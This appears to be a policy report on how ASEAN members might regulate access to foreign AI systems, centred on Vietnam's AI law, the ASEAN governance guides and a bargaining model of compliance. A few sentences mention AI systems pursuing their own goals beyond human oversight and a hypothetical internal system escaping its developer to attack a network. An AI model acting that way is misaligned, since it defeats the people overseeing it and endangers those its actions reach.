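# Regulating access to foreign AI systems in Southeast Asia: ASEAN's options for acting together

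## ASEAN, its members' AI rules and the foreign developers

A country regulates access to foreign AI systems when it sets conditions that foreign companies must meet before offering their systems there. This matters in Southeast Asia because people, banks, hospitals and ministries there depend mostly on systems developed by companies in the United States and China. A regulator in Jakarta or Manila has no say over what data goes into those systems, which languages they are tested in, or when a new version replaces an old one. Governments in the region can respond separately or try to act together through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), an intergovernmental body of eleven states that decides by consensus.

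The American suppliers include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), all frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Well-known Chinese suppliers include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Many businesses reach the models through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and have been building data centres in the region. According to *Beyond the Matrix*, a 2025 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, in 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand and Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia, and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud matched them. Even when a model runs in a Thai or Malaysian data centre, its developer in California or Hangzhou still makes the decisions about it.

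Some governments dislike this position. Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, wants developing countries to master AI, not just consume it, as Prayoga (2026) reported in *Prabowo Minta Negara Berkembang Tak Cuma jadi Konsumen AI, Dorong Akses Ristek*. A more practical complaint is about language. In the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, ASEAN (2025) noted that leading Western models had performed poorly in Thai and Vietnamese and had missed cultural context. Local teams are building alternatives. VinAI, a Vietnamese company, trained its PhoGPT model on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese text. Singapore's national AI programme makes SEA-LION, a family of models covering eleven languages used in the region, and Thai public bodies are building ThaiLLM partly to reduce reliance on foreign systems.

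### A bank and a foreign model

One example can illustrate most of the terms used in this subject. A bank in Jakarta buys a screening tool to help it decide who gets a loan. The Indonesian software firm that sells the tool built it on a model from a company in California.

The Californian company is the developer because it trained the model. This is a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and on which other companies build products, so the developer need not have designed it with Indonesian loans in mind. The software firm is the provider because it places the tool on the market under its own name, even if it wrote very little of the tool itself. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. These roles can overlap. If the Californian company sold a finished assistant directly to the bank, it would be both developer and provider.

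The software firm could instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's further involvement. The developer could not then switch off or change the firm's copy, and might never learn that the bank uses it. This suits a government that fears losing supply, but makes it harder for a government to get answers from the developer, which may have no sales or staff in Indonesia.

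An access condition is a requirement that a foreign company must meet to offer an AI system lawfully in a market. For example, Indonesia might require test results from loan files written in Bahasa Indonesia before any bank relies on the system. The reason for such a condition is that suppliers usually test in Europe or the United States, and good results on English-language data do not show how a model handles local files (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*).

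Deciding who should carry the duty is harder, and ASEAN's own terms are little help. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) defines a developer as "an entity that designs, codes, or produces an AI system" and a deployer as one that uses or implements such a system. Its definitions include no separate term for a provider. The Californian company and the Jakarta software firm are therefore both developers, although the first may be among the richest companies in the world and the second may employ twelve people. Rules that used this definition and placed heavy duties on developers would apply to both companies.

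### What ASEAN can and cannot do

ASEAN's members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste (which joined in October 2025) and Vietnam. Under the ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, they decide by consultation and consensus, so one government's firm objection can usually stop a proposal. The Charter also commits them not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN's secretariat in Jakarta organises meetings and follows up on agreements, but neither it nor any other ASEAN body can license, inspect or fine an AI company.

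The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly in every member state, and the EU's AI Office can enforce duties on providers of general-purpose models. ASEAN has no equivalent law or office, so a foreign developer deals with each national authority separately.

ASEAN governments can still make binding promises to each other. Their economic ministers signed a digital economy agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026 (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*). But a treaty of this sort puts obligations on states, so regulating companies still requires national law.

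The members also differ greatly in what they could enforce. CSIS cites a ranking of governments' readiness for AI that puts Singapore 2nd in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd, and concludes that a uniform regulatory approach may be impractical or even impossible. The ranking measures general readiness, not the ability to test a frontier model, which very few governments have. Still, the gap is wide enough that any common rule has to work for a ministry with almost no specialist staff.

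ASEAN has so far worked on AI through its digital ministers and has produced advice. The ministers published the first guide in February 2024. It recommended a working group with representatives of every member state, and that group later led the guide's 2025 expansion to cover generative AI, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

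### The two ASEAN guides

The 2024 guide concerns what its drafters call traditional AI, the kind that classifies data or makes predictions, in commercial use. Companies are its main readers. It rests on seven principles:

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when an AI system has a part in a decision, and should get reasons they can follow.
- Fairness and equity: deployers should test regularly for bias and correct what they find.
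- Security and safety: developers and deployers should reduce risks to an acceptable level and protect systems against attack.
- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and society, and its makers should guard against harm.
- Privacy and data governance: companies should handle personal data properly and keep track of data quality.
- Accountability and integrity: humans should remain in control of the system and answerable for it.
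- Robustness and reliability: systems should cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

To put the principles into practice, a company sets up internal oversight, such as an ethics board with members from several disciplines. It assesses the risk of each use and picks one of three levels of human involvement: a person makes the final decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the system acts alone. It manages risk from data collection through monitoring after launch, and it tells customers and staff where it uses AI. For the bank in Jakarta, a sensible reading is that a loan officer should approve the tool's refusals, or at least be able to overturn them, and that the bank should keep enough records to reconstruct a decision later.

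ASEAN's guide is weakest on foreign suppliers. It advises deployers that buy a system from a developer to "work together with these developers to achieve transparency". A large bank may have the commercial weight to get answers this way, but a rural lender probably does not. The guide is voluntary and does not oblige a foreign developer to reply. ASEAN also states that the guide does not replace any existing or upcoming law.

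ASEAN's advice to governments is milder still. It recommends that they train workers, support start-ups, invest in research, raise public awareness and encourage businesses to use governance tools. These recommendations do not include licensing, inspection or penalties.

ASEAN's digital ministers launched the expansion, which is again voluntary, in January 2025, as Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content, so it applies much more directly to frontier developers' products. ASEAN lists six present risks: persuasive mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, loss of privacy, and bias. It separately discusses the possibility that advanced models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or could pursue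 their own goals without human oversight. ASEAN reported a broad consensus that the technology of the time was not capable of escaping human control. That judgement is almost two years old, and developers have since replaced those models several times.

The recommendations fall into nine areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. ASEAN addressed them to regional policymakers only as "areas for ASEAN to explore" and expressly left out national policy.

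Two of those areas directly concern foreign suppliers. Under accountability, ASEAN suggests that developers, cloud companies, deployers and regulators work out who is responsible for what, much as cloud computing contracts commonly divide security duties between the host and the customer. This would probably produce another voluntary framework. Under trusted development, ASEAN proposes a shared list of what upstream developers should tell the businesses that use their models, similar to an ingredients label on food. ASEAN adds that disclosure must leave room for trade secrets but does not specify how much.

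The disclosure list comes closest to an access condition of anything in the two guides, but developers currently choose whether to fill it in. If members agreed on its contents, any of them could later make the list compulsory at home without designing its own format, and a developer could prepare the same answers for several countries.

Opinion on the guides is divided. Huang and Lee, writing on the website LawTech.Asia, argue that governments already have a good regional basis for domestic rules and need not copy the European Union, China or the United States. They expect common reference points to make national frameworks more compatible. Huang heads AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, though she wrote in a personal capacity. CSIS is more critical, saying that the guides may deter little without enforcement and that members may apply them inconsistently. Tupaz, Huesca and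 Bayongan (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, grant that soft law suits countries with uneven capacity, but they warn that people's protection will then depend on where they live.

Huang and Lee seem right that shared terms and formats are useful, and it would be wasteful for eleven governments to each draft their own. But their argument does not address the bank's problem, because a reference point helps governments that have already decided to impose a duty and has little effect on a supplier that faces none.

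### Where each member stands

National law determines whether a supplier has a duty. As of December 2026, one ASEAN member has a general AI law in force.

| Member | Position in December 2026 | General AI law in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Statute in force since 1 March 2026, with transition periods for systems already in use | Yes |
| Thailand | Draft law | No |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill due in Parliament early in 2027 | No |
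| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations awaiting signature in September 2026, with no news of a signature since; proposal for a bill | No |
| Singapore | Guidance, testing tools and supervision by sector | No |
| Philippines | Executive order of 12 November 2026; bills in the House of Representatives | No |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Timor-Leste | No AI-specific law | No |

Vietnam's law applies to foreign providers of high-risk systems, which face stricter duties because of the harm their use could cause. Existing systems have a year from 1 March 2026 to comply, while those in finance, healthcare and education have until September 2027. Kashyap recounts that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium two days before the law was due to start, but the law took effect on schedule.

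Malaysia looks most likely to follow. Its planned AI bill would cover both developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in The Star's *Gobind* (2026) that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. On 24 November he told Parliament that the bill would also introduce incident reporting, and that the government was developing an AI safety institute to research and test for risks, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The bill has not yet reached Parliament, and how it treats companies with no Malaysian office will depend on its text.

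Indonesia is harder to predict. In July its government was preparing an AI roadmap and ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026), and by September two presidential regulations on these subjects lacked only the president's signature. Yet on 17 November a parliamentary commission proposed a full AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, complained that Indonesia still had no such regulation while Malaysia and Singapore had moved ahead. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports the reply from the head of the legislation committee, who said the bill could join the short-term list only if the required academic paper was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list. An Indonesian statute in 2027 is possible but too uncertain to rely on.

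In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November, adopting a national governance framework and creating a National AI Council that reports to him (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy, infra*, 2026). The order partly addresses a complaint Tupaz and colleagues made in June, that Philippine efforts were scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. It coordinates agencies, but imposing duties on OpenAI or Alibaba would probably require a statute. Candidate bills have been before the House since July 2025. *HB 00013* (Policy Observatory, 2025) would define and penalise prohibited acts, and *HB 00057* (Policy Observatory, 2025) would create a Bureau of AI Systems.

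Singapore has the most capable regulators in the region and has chosen not to pass a general AI law. It relies on a model governance framework, on AI Verify (a government-backed toolkit for assessing AI systems) and on the authorities that already supervise each sector. In banking, for example, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the central bank and financial regulator) examined several banks' handling of AI in 2024 and then issued a list of good practices. These include knowing what the bank's AI systems do, testing them before and after launch, asking suppliers to report changes to a model, and keeping records for inspectors. The authority cannot fine a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but it can consider the departure when assessing the bank's risk and then supervise the bank more closely. Kashyap recommends this approach to countries that are still drafting laws, arguing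 that a regulator who cannot reach a developer in California can always reach the local institution that chose the model.

The bank in Jakarta is already in a similar position. Indonesia's financial regulator has issued its own guidance on AI in banking, and consumer and data protection laws apply to the bank whatever happens to the presidential regulations. The method depends on a licensed institution, such as a bank or hospital, standing between the model and the public, so it does not cover a child who opens a foreign chatbot on a phone. Children's emotional dependence on AI companions and chatbots was among the harms that worried Malaysia's minister in November.

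## Working out what a national law can reach

Before drafting an access condition, a regulator needs to list the foreign system's points of contact with the country. Even a child's use of a chatbot on a phone involves several: the app came from a store, a parent may pay for it by card, and the company may have a sales office nearby. For each one, the regulator has to ask what it could order and whether the recipient could carry out the order.

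| Point of contact | What a regulator could order there | Where the order falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Local office | Answer questions, hand over documents, pay fines | Sales staff may have no access to the model |
| App store | Remove the app from the national storefront | The website keeps working |
| Payment company | Stop processing subscriptions | Free versions need no payment |
| Cloud region (a group of data centres that a cloud company runs in one area) | Stop hosting the system, preserve records | Customers can connect to a data centre in the next country |
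| Reseller | Stop selling, disclose its contract with the developer | It may know little about the model |
| Deployer | Test the system, keep records, stop using it | It depends on the supplier for information |
| User | Refrain from banned uses, such as fraud with deepfakes | Officials cannot watch millions of people |

The middle column applies only where a statute grants the power. Vietnam's AI law, for instance, imposes duties on developers, providers, deployers and users, but not on app stores or payment companies as such, so an order to a payment company in Hanoi would need a basis in another law.

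### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state can make rules for conduct outside its borders, and many do when the conduct has effects at home. Vietnam, for example, could require a Californian company to report any fault that injures a Vietnamese patient. The power to enforce such a rule is separate and mostly stops at the border. Vietnamese inspectors may not search an office in San Francisco without American consent, and American courts do not ordinarily collect fines for foreign governments. An injured patient would have a better chance of getting an American court to enforce a Vietnamese judgment for compensation, depending on the court.

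A foreign company therefore obeys mainly because it has, or wants, staff, bank accounts, a licence or paying customers in the country. A company with none of these can break a valid law and lose little. So anyone judging a draft law has to check both what foreign conduct it covers and who inside the country would feel the consequences of a breach.

### Whom Vietnam's law covers

Vietnam has the only general AI statute in ASEAN, so its law is the only finished text available for working out what a national law can reach. Article 2 of Law 134/2025/QH15 covers Vietnamese organisations and individuals, and foreign ones "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam", in the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those activities are research, development, provision, deployment and use. The law excludes systems solely for defence,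 security or cryptography.

The law's reach depends heavily on the last three words of the quotation. A draft of October 2025, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), also covered activities abroad that affected users or organisations in Vietnam. The enacted law lacks that wording and does not define when a company in California is active "in Viet Nam". Article 14 imposes duties on foreign providers whose high-risk systems "are provided in Viet Nam", so selling to Vietnamese customers from abroad evidently counts. The law probably does not cover a company that only trains a model that Vietnamese people later happen to use.

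Unlike the ASEAN guide, the law separates developers from providers. A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes a model or system and directly controls its methods, data or parameters. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. Developers appear chiefly in Article 12, on incidents, and Article 29, on compensation.

### Duties that follow the use

Under Article 10, a provider classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk before putting it into use. If the system is high or medium risk, the provider must prepare a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. No official approves the classification. The portal automatically issues an identification code, according to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), an account of the implementing decree by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. If inspectors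 later find discrepancies or dishonest declarations, the authorities can require a new classification or more documents, or suspend use of the system.

The implementing decree, 142/2026, took effect on 1 May. Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* reproduces its Article 6, which limits classification to systems and counts a model only as a component of a particular system. Article 6 also defines a high-risk system as one on a list that the prime minister issues.

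That list, Decision 33/2026, came into force on 15 August. It contains 46 systems, with 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two in healthcare, two in banking and one in court proceedings, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). A new frontier model is covered only if somebody puts it to a listed use, even if it is more capable than its predecessors.

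The October draft contained rules on powerful models, none of which are in the enacted law. It had a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers would have had to run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), report serious incidents and, above certain thresholds, notify the authorities before launch. The authorities could have banned a non-compliant model from the Vietnamese market.

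The list is also narrower than its headings suggest. A credit-scoring tool is high-risk only if it leads to automated loan decisions without independent approval by a credit officer. If the Jakarta bank moved its screening tool to Hanoi and had a loan officer approve each decision, the tool would fall outside the list. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that many other entries also depend on the absence of meaningful human review. This gives banks a good reason to keep people involved, but also an easy way to avoid the rules, because a bank's records look much the same whether an officer thinks about each case or approves every recommendation without reading it. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to check how often officers disagree with the tool.

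For the systems that do make the list, the duties are substantial:

- The system must pass a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the legal requirements) before use and again after any significant change. Decision 33 specifies which systems need an outside certifier and which the provider may assess itself.
- The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can intervene.
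- The provider must tell the deployer what the system is for, under what conditions it is safe and which risks the provider has identified, under a decree provision set out by Nam Dương, in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*.
- The deployer must monitor the system, keep it to its stated purpose, and warn the provider and the authorities of serious dangers.

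Incident duties apply at every risk level. When a system causes or threatens serious harm, its developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require suspension, recall or reassessment. Under the decree, providers and deployers must file a first report within 72 hours for an urgent incident and within five working days for other serious incidents, with a follow-up within 15 days.

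### Local presence and inspection

Article 14(6), the main rule for companies abroad, requires a foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative, meaning a person or firm in the country that answers to the regulator. The difference matters because a contact point may be little more than a mailing address.

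Earlier drafts placed stricter requirements on foreign providers. The October draft required a foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a Vietnamese legal entity or an agent to deal with registration and answer for violations, and a provider of a medium-risk system to have a local representative or contact. In February 2026 the ministry consulted on a draft decree with a local operations requirement for foreign providers, but the final version left it out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins considered it still uncertain how the law's presence rule applies to services sold across the border. The enacted law also doesn't specify whether an authorised representative must pay if the foreign company does not. Other governments copying the clause should add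 a rule on this, because a representative with no liability and no money does little for a regulator except speed up replies.

Under Article 14, providers must explain a high-risk system's purpose, main types of input data and risk controls, and how it works in functional terms. They need not disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters, a limit that is also relevant to trade commitments. Article 28 goes further during inspections, when the organisations concerned must hand over technical files, logs, training data and whatever else inspectors need to find the cause of a violation or incident, subject to intellectual property law. Article 31 obliges officials to keep any source code they receive secret, so the drafters evidently expected some to reach the state. It is unsettled how Articles 14 and 28 fit together if, for example, an inspector investigating a death requests source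 code under Article 28 and the company's lawyers rely on Article 14 to refuse.

For the classification dossier, at least, the decree clearly limits disclosure to information that the provider can lawfully access and controls, and it generally exempts source code, parameters and raw training data. A Vietnamese firm building on a Californian model cannot access most of what a regulator would want to know about that model, so it has little to disclose about it.

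### The missing scale of fines

Vietnam's AI law contains no rule for fining AI companies a percentage of their global revenue, although some commentaries report that it does. Article 29(1) provides for administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution, depending on how serious the violation is, and for compensation under civil law. It sets no amount and does not mention revenue, and Article 29(5) leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the government. The October draft contained no figure either. The EU's AI Act bases its largest fines on worldwide turnover, and some writers may have assumed that Vietnam copied it.

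Another figure in circulation, 1 billion dong (somewhat under $40,000), comes from a draft and is not in the enacted law. The newspaper Lao Động ran a headline about a maximum fine of that size for individuals beside an unrelated report, Phạm's *Individuals who violate traffic laws will be fined up to 75 million*.

It is unclear whether the government has since issued a decree on penalties under the AI law. Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Public Security has proposed sanctions for spreading AI-generated fakes, but in a separate draft decree on cybersecurity and personal data. Until a scale of fines appears, the clearest tools under the AI law are orders to suspend or recall a system and the publication of inspection findings. These could hurt a company with many Vietnamese customers but might have little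 effect on one with few.

### A foreign chatbot sold to consumers

Suppose a company in California sells chatbot subscriptions to people in Vietnam over the internet and has no Vietnamese office. It is both developer and provider. The law excludes personal, non-commercial use from the role of deployer, so there is no deployer and the company alone is responsible.

A general chatbot is not among the 46 listed systems. A tutoring version might be, since the list includes systems that offer self-study content based on school curricula and draw on uncontrolled data sources, according to the summary in *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (Thuy Dung, 2026). A general chatbot would probably count as medium risk because people can mistake its output for a human's. Its provider would have to notify the ministry, let users know they are dealing with AI, add machine-readable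 marks to generated images, audio and video, report serious incidents, and explain the system when officials ask during an inspection or after an incident.

The company would not need a contact point or a representative, because Article 14(6) covers only high-risk systems. If it ignored an order to suspend the service, the ministry could do little directly except write to it in California. The ministry could turn to the app store or the payment company, but it would need authority from another law to compel them, and blocking the service on the network raises other problems. The regulator's position is weakest in this case of the three, even though this is where a frontier developer deals most directly with the public.

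### A foreign model inside a hospital's product

Suppose a hospital in Da Nang builds a tool to sort emergency patients by urgency. The tool sends each patient's details to an American company's model and displays the answer under the hospital's own name. The hospital is therefore both provider and deployer, and the American company is the developer.

A hospital tool that sorts patients probably does not count as high-risk. The high-risk entries for healthcare cover AI in surgical robots and in other automated machinery that treats patients without staff confirming each relevant change of settings. The government's summary is slightly broader and includes systems that assist surgery, but it does not cover sorting patients either. The hospital would classify the tool as medium or low risk and remain subject to ordinary health law. However, Article 6 calls for stricter risk management in healthcare,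 and the Ministry of Health could issue detailed rules under it.

If the hospital's product instead adjusts the dose from a drug pump without a nurse's confirmation, it is on the list, and the hospital must show that it has controlled, within its technical capacity, the quality of training data it has never seen. The October draft would have helped, because it required the provider of a general-purpose model behind a high-risk system to supply the technical information, documents and tools needed to account for that system. The enacted law places no equivalent duty on that provider.

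If the pump injures a patient even though everyone followed the rules, Article 29(2) requires the deployer, here the hospital, to pay first. Tilleke & Gibbins' July alert described this as strict liability even for a fully compliant provider, but under the text the patient claims against the hospital. The hospital may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. A large developer's standard terms usually limit its liability, so the hospital may well be unable to recover all it paid.

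Updates are also a problem. If the American company replaces the model and the change is significant enough, the hospital has to arrange a new conformity assessment, perhaps without having received any notice. Kashyap proposes contract terms requiring advance notice of updates, deadlines for reporting incidents, help with regulatory inspections and a right to suspend use. He argues that a supplier's refusal to disclose does not prove that its model is unsafe, but that the institution should then test more, narrow the use or decline to rely on the system. This is sound advice for a hospital with some choice of supplier. A small clinic will mostly have to accept the terms it is offered, so a statutory duty on the developer would serve it better.

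### An open-weight model run locally

In the third case, a software firm in Hanoi downloads a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tunes it on Vietnamese loan files and sells it to banks as a tool that grants or refuses credit automatically. The firm is the provider, and it is also a developer because the definition covers fine-tuning. The banks are deployers, and the system is on the high-risk list.

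In some ways the regulator is better placed than with the American model. The firm holds the parameters on its own machines, so inspectors could examine the exact version in use. The regulator could also enforce an order to stop selling the tool, because the firm has an address and a bank account in Hanoi.

The original developer is harder to reach, because it published the model worldwide and may have no contract with anyone in Vietnam. Publication alone probably does not amount to taking part in AI activities in Vietnam. Even if it does, the decree excludes models themselves from classification, so the developer has nothing to classify or notify. A recall would achieve little because the developer cannot retrieve copies. The Hanoi firm is responsible for the system, but it may know almost nothing about the original training data or about faults that appear only in unusual circumstances.

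The October draft would have divided this responsibility. It exempted open-source models from the duties to publish risk information and supply documents to users, unless they carried systemic risk. The exemption did not cover anyone who used an open-source model to offer a high-risk system under their own name. This was sensible because it put the burden on whoever chose the dangerous use without discouraging people from sharing models freely. The enacted law reaches a similar result more simply, by leaving the original model alone and regulating the system built on it. But it has no counterpart to the draft's exception for the most powerful open models. A ban under that exception could have stopped Vietnamese companies from selling products based on such a model, though it would have done very little about copies already on private computers.

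A private person who runs the model on a laptop is only a user. Article 7 still forbids them from creating fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order, and from systematically deceiving people with simulated versions of real individuals. Enforcing these bans is ordinary police work done after the fact, and no access condition would make it easier.

### Decisions made abroad

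In all three cases, Vietnamese law does not govern how the foreign company trained its model, because the statute covers research and development only in Vietnam. The foreign developer therefore controls training, testing for dangerous abilities and release. It can also use a model internally for as long as it likes before offering it to anyone. Even the more ambitious October draft excluded training and testing that stayed entirely within an organisation and did not affect outsiders.

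Broader wording would not change much. If the National Assembly restored the phrase about effects in Vietnam, the ministry would have a clearer right to complain about a foreign training decision but still could not inspect it. A government can influence such decisions indirectly by requiring evidence about them before a system is sold. For example, it can refuse to let a listed system operate until somebody produces test results in Vietnamese. The foreign developer may then run the tests or give up the sale, depending on how much it wants the market.

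Such a condition also does not reach a model that the developer never offers in the country. If an AI company abroad loses control of an internal system and the system attacks a Vietnamese network, Vietnam can investigate the attack as a crime, but it had no say in how the company guarded the system. It depends on the developer's home government or an international agreement to regulate those safeguards.

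### The request for an 18-month moratorium

On 27 February 2026, the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked Hanoi for its moratorium, arguing that companies needed more time to comply, according to Kashyap. The implementing decree was still out for consultation and companies had not seen the final list of high-risk systems, so they did not yet know what they would have to comply with. In Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*, Tran Van Tri of the legal information service LuatVietnam also called for more specific guidance on labelling, intellectual property and liability.

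Later events partly supported the complaint. The decree came two months after the law took effect, and the list took effect three and a half months after the decree. By 5 June the ministry had neither launched the portal for the notifications that Article 10 already required nor announced another formal way to submit them. Kashyap accepts that postponement can be reasonable, and points out that the European Union deferred its deadlines because technical standards were not ready.

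The case against a general moratorium rests on how much time companies already had. An eighteen-month moratorium from 1 March 2026 would have ended on 1 September 2027, which is already the deadline for existing systems in healthcare, education and finance. Other listed systems already in operation when Decision 33 took effect have until 1 March 2027, as do those put into use in the following six months. So in December 2026 no operator of a listed system has reached its deadline for the high-risk duties. A moratorium would have given existing systems outside those three sectors six more months. It would also have suspended simpler duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, which hardly need eighteen months of preparation.

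A moratorium on the whole law might also have removed a safeguard. During the transition, the authorities can suspend or terminate an existing system that they judge to pose a risk of serious harm, and they would have lost that power unless the government preserved it separately. Banks and hospitals would still have been bound by their existing laws, as Kashyap notes. Postponement is therefore less dangerous than it sounds, but institutions also have no excuse for waiting to test what they buy.

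Vietnam was right to refuse the blanket delay, but it started the compliance period too early for some duties. Malaysia can avoid this problem in its own bill by starting the period only once it has published the list of high-risk systems and opened the notification portal.

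## Estimating the bargaining power of a market

A foreign company will obey an order from the Vietnamese government only if obeying costs it less than it expects to lose by refusing. Regulators cannot see the company's accounts, but they can estimate both amounts roughly. These estimates help them rule out demands that the company would refuse because the market is too small.

### Comply, ignore or withdraw

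Suppose a government makes a demand of a foreign AI company. The company can comply, ignore the demand and keep selling, or withdraw. Six quantities determine which choice pays best:

- R is the company's yearly margin from the market, meaning its revenue minus the cost of serving customers there.
- C is the yearly cost of complying.
- S is the expected cost of other countries copying the demand once the company has given in.
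- q is the chance that the government excludes a company that ignores it.
- L is the share of the margin that the company loses if excluded. It is usually below 1 because some customers get round a block.
- F is the fine that comes with exclusion.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Comply | R − C − S |
| Ignore | R − q(L × R + F) |
| Withdraw | 0 |

A company does better by complying with a rule than by ignoring it when C + S is less than q(L × R + F), which is the government's leverage expressed in money. Complying must also be better than withdrawing from the market, which requires R to be greater than C + S.

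In this invented example, ten markets each give the company a margin of $5 million a year. Each has its own rule, which costs $8 million a year to follow. The chance of exclusion is 0.5, exclusion destroys 80% of the margin, and there are no fines and no copying.

In any one of these markets, complying yields 5 − 8 = −3, while ignoring the rule yields 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the company ignores it. A fine would not make the company comply. Any fine above 6 makes ignoring the rule worse than leaving, but complying would still lose the company 3, so it leaves.

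If the ten governments adopt one common rule, the company can satisfy it everywhere for a total of 8. Complying yields 50 − 8 = 42 and ignoring the rule yields 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 30, so the company complies. The governments' combined leverage is still 20, so in this example the whole gain from acting together comes from reducing the cost of compliance from 80 under ten separate rules to 8.

| Situation | Comply | Ignore | Best choice |
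|---|---|---|---|
| One market with its own rule | −3 | 3 | Ignore |
| Ten markets with a common rule | 42 | 30 | Comply |
| Common rule, S = 15 | 27 | 30 | Ignore |
| Common rule, S = 15, q = 0.6 | 27 | 26 | Comply |

The third row shows why a company might refuse a demand it could easily afford. If it expects India or Brazil to demand the same thing, it also counts the cost of complying there, and in this example it refuses whenever S is above 12. Raising the chance of exclusion to 0.6 makes complying slightly better than refusing again. If one of the ten markets then dropped out, complying would yield 22 and ignoring the demand would yield 23.4, so the company would gain by persuading a single member to undercut the rest.

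The example treats compliance as a yearly cost. If it were a one-off cost of 8 and the company looked ten years ahead, a single market would produce the same totals as ten markets in one year, 42 against 30. This ignores interest and assumes that exclusion would be immediate and permanent. A company's long planning horizon can therefore make up for a market's small size. But this works less well for AI than for products such as electrical plugs, because developers replace their models several times a year and any tests have to be repeated.

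### Users and subscribers

The best regional figures are for users. Google, the Singapore state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain publish a yearly report on the region's digital economy, *e-Conomy SEA*. The 2026 edition counts 243 million users of generative AI, or 58% of the working population, according to Xinhua's *Southeast Asia digital economy to reach 368 bln USD in 2026* (2026). The edition covers every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste. Google's *Hi Southeast Asia, how can I help?* puts Gemini's users in the region at over 100 million. Adding companies' counts together would overstate the total, since many people use more than one service.

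Figures for single countries are patchier. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives country ranks and shares for ChatGPT but not numbers of users, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows regional growth as an index. The table below combines these partial figures. The growth rates for Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam come from TechNave's *OpenAI* and date from when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users worldwide. The survey shares for Malaysia and the Philippines come from PhilSTAR Life's *Pinoys among top ChatGPT users in the world* (2025), and the broader Philippine figure comes from Gadgets Magazine's *E-CONOMY SEA 2026* (2026). For Singapore, Malay Mail (2025) reported Anthropic's comparison with the United States, and Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore's year in prompts as ChatGPT usage jumps over 50%* gives the latest growth rate.

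| Country | Published evidence of demand |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | Among the top five countries for weekly ChatGPT users; users up 330% in a year |
| Malaysia | 48.4% of internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month; weekly users up 330% in a year |
| Philippines | 42.4% of internet users on the same survey; 53% of the working population uses standalone generative AI services |
| Singapore | More use of Claude per person than in the United States; weekly ChatGPT users up more than 50% in a year |
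| Thailand | Weekly ChatGPT users up more than 700% in a year |
| Vietnam | Weekly ChatGPT users up more than 700% in a year |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Timor-Leste | OpenAI has sold its cheap ChatGPT plan there since October 2025 |

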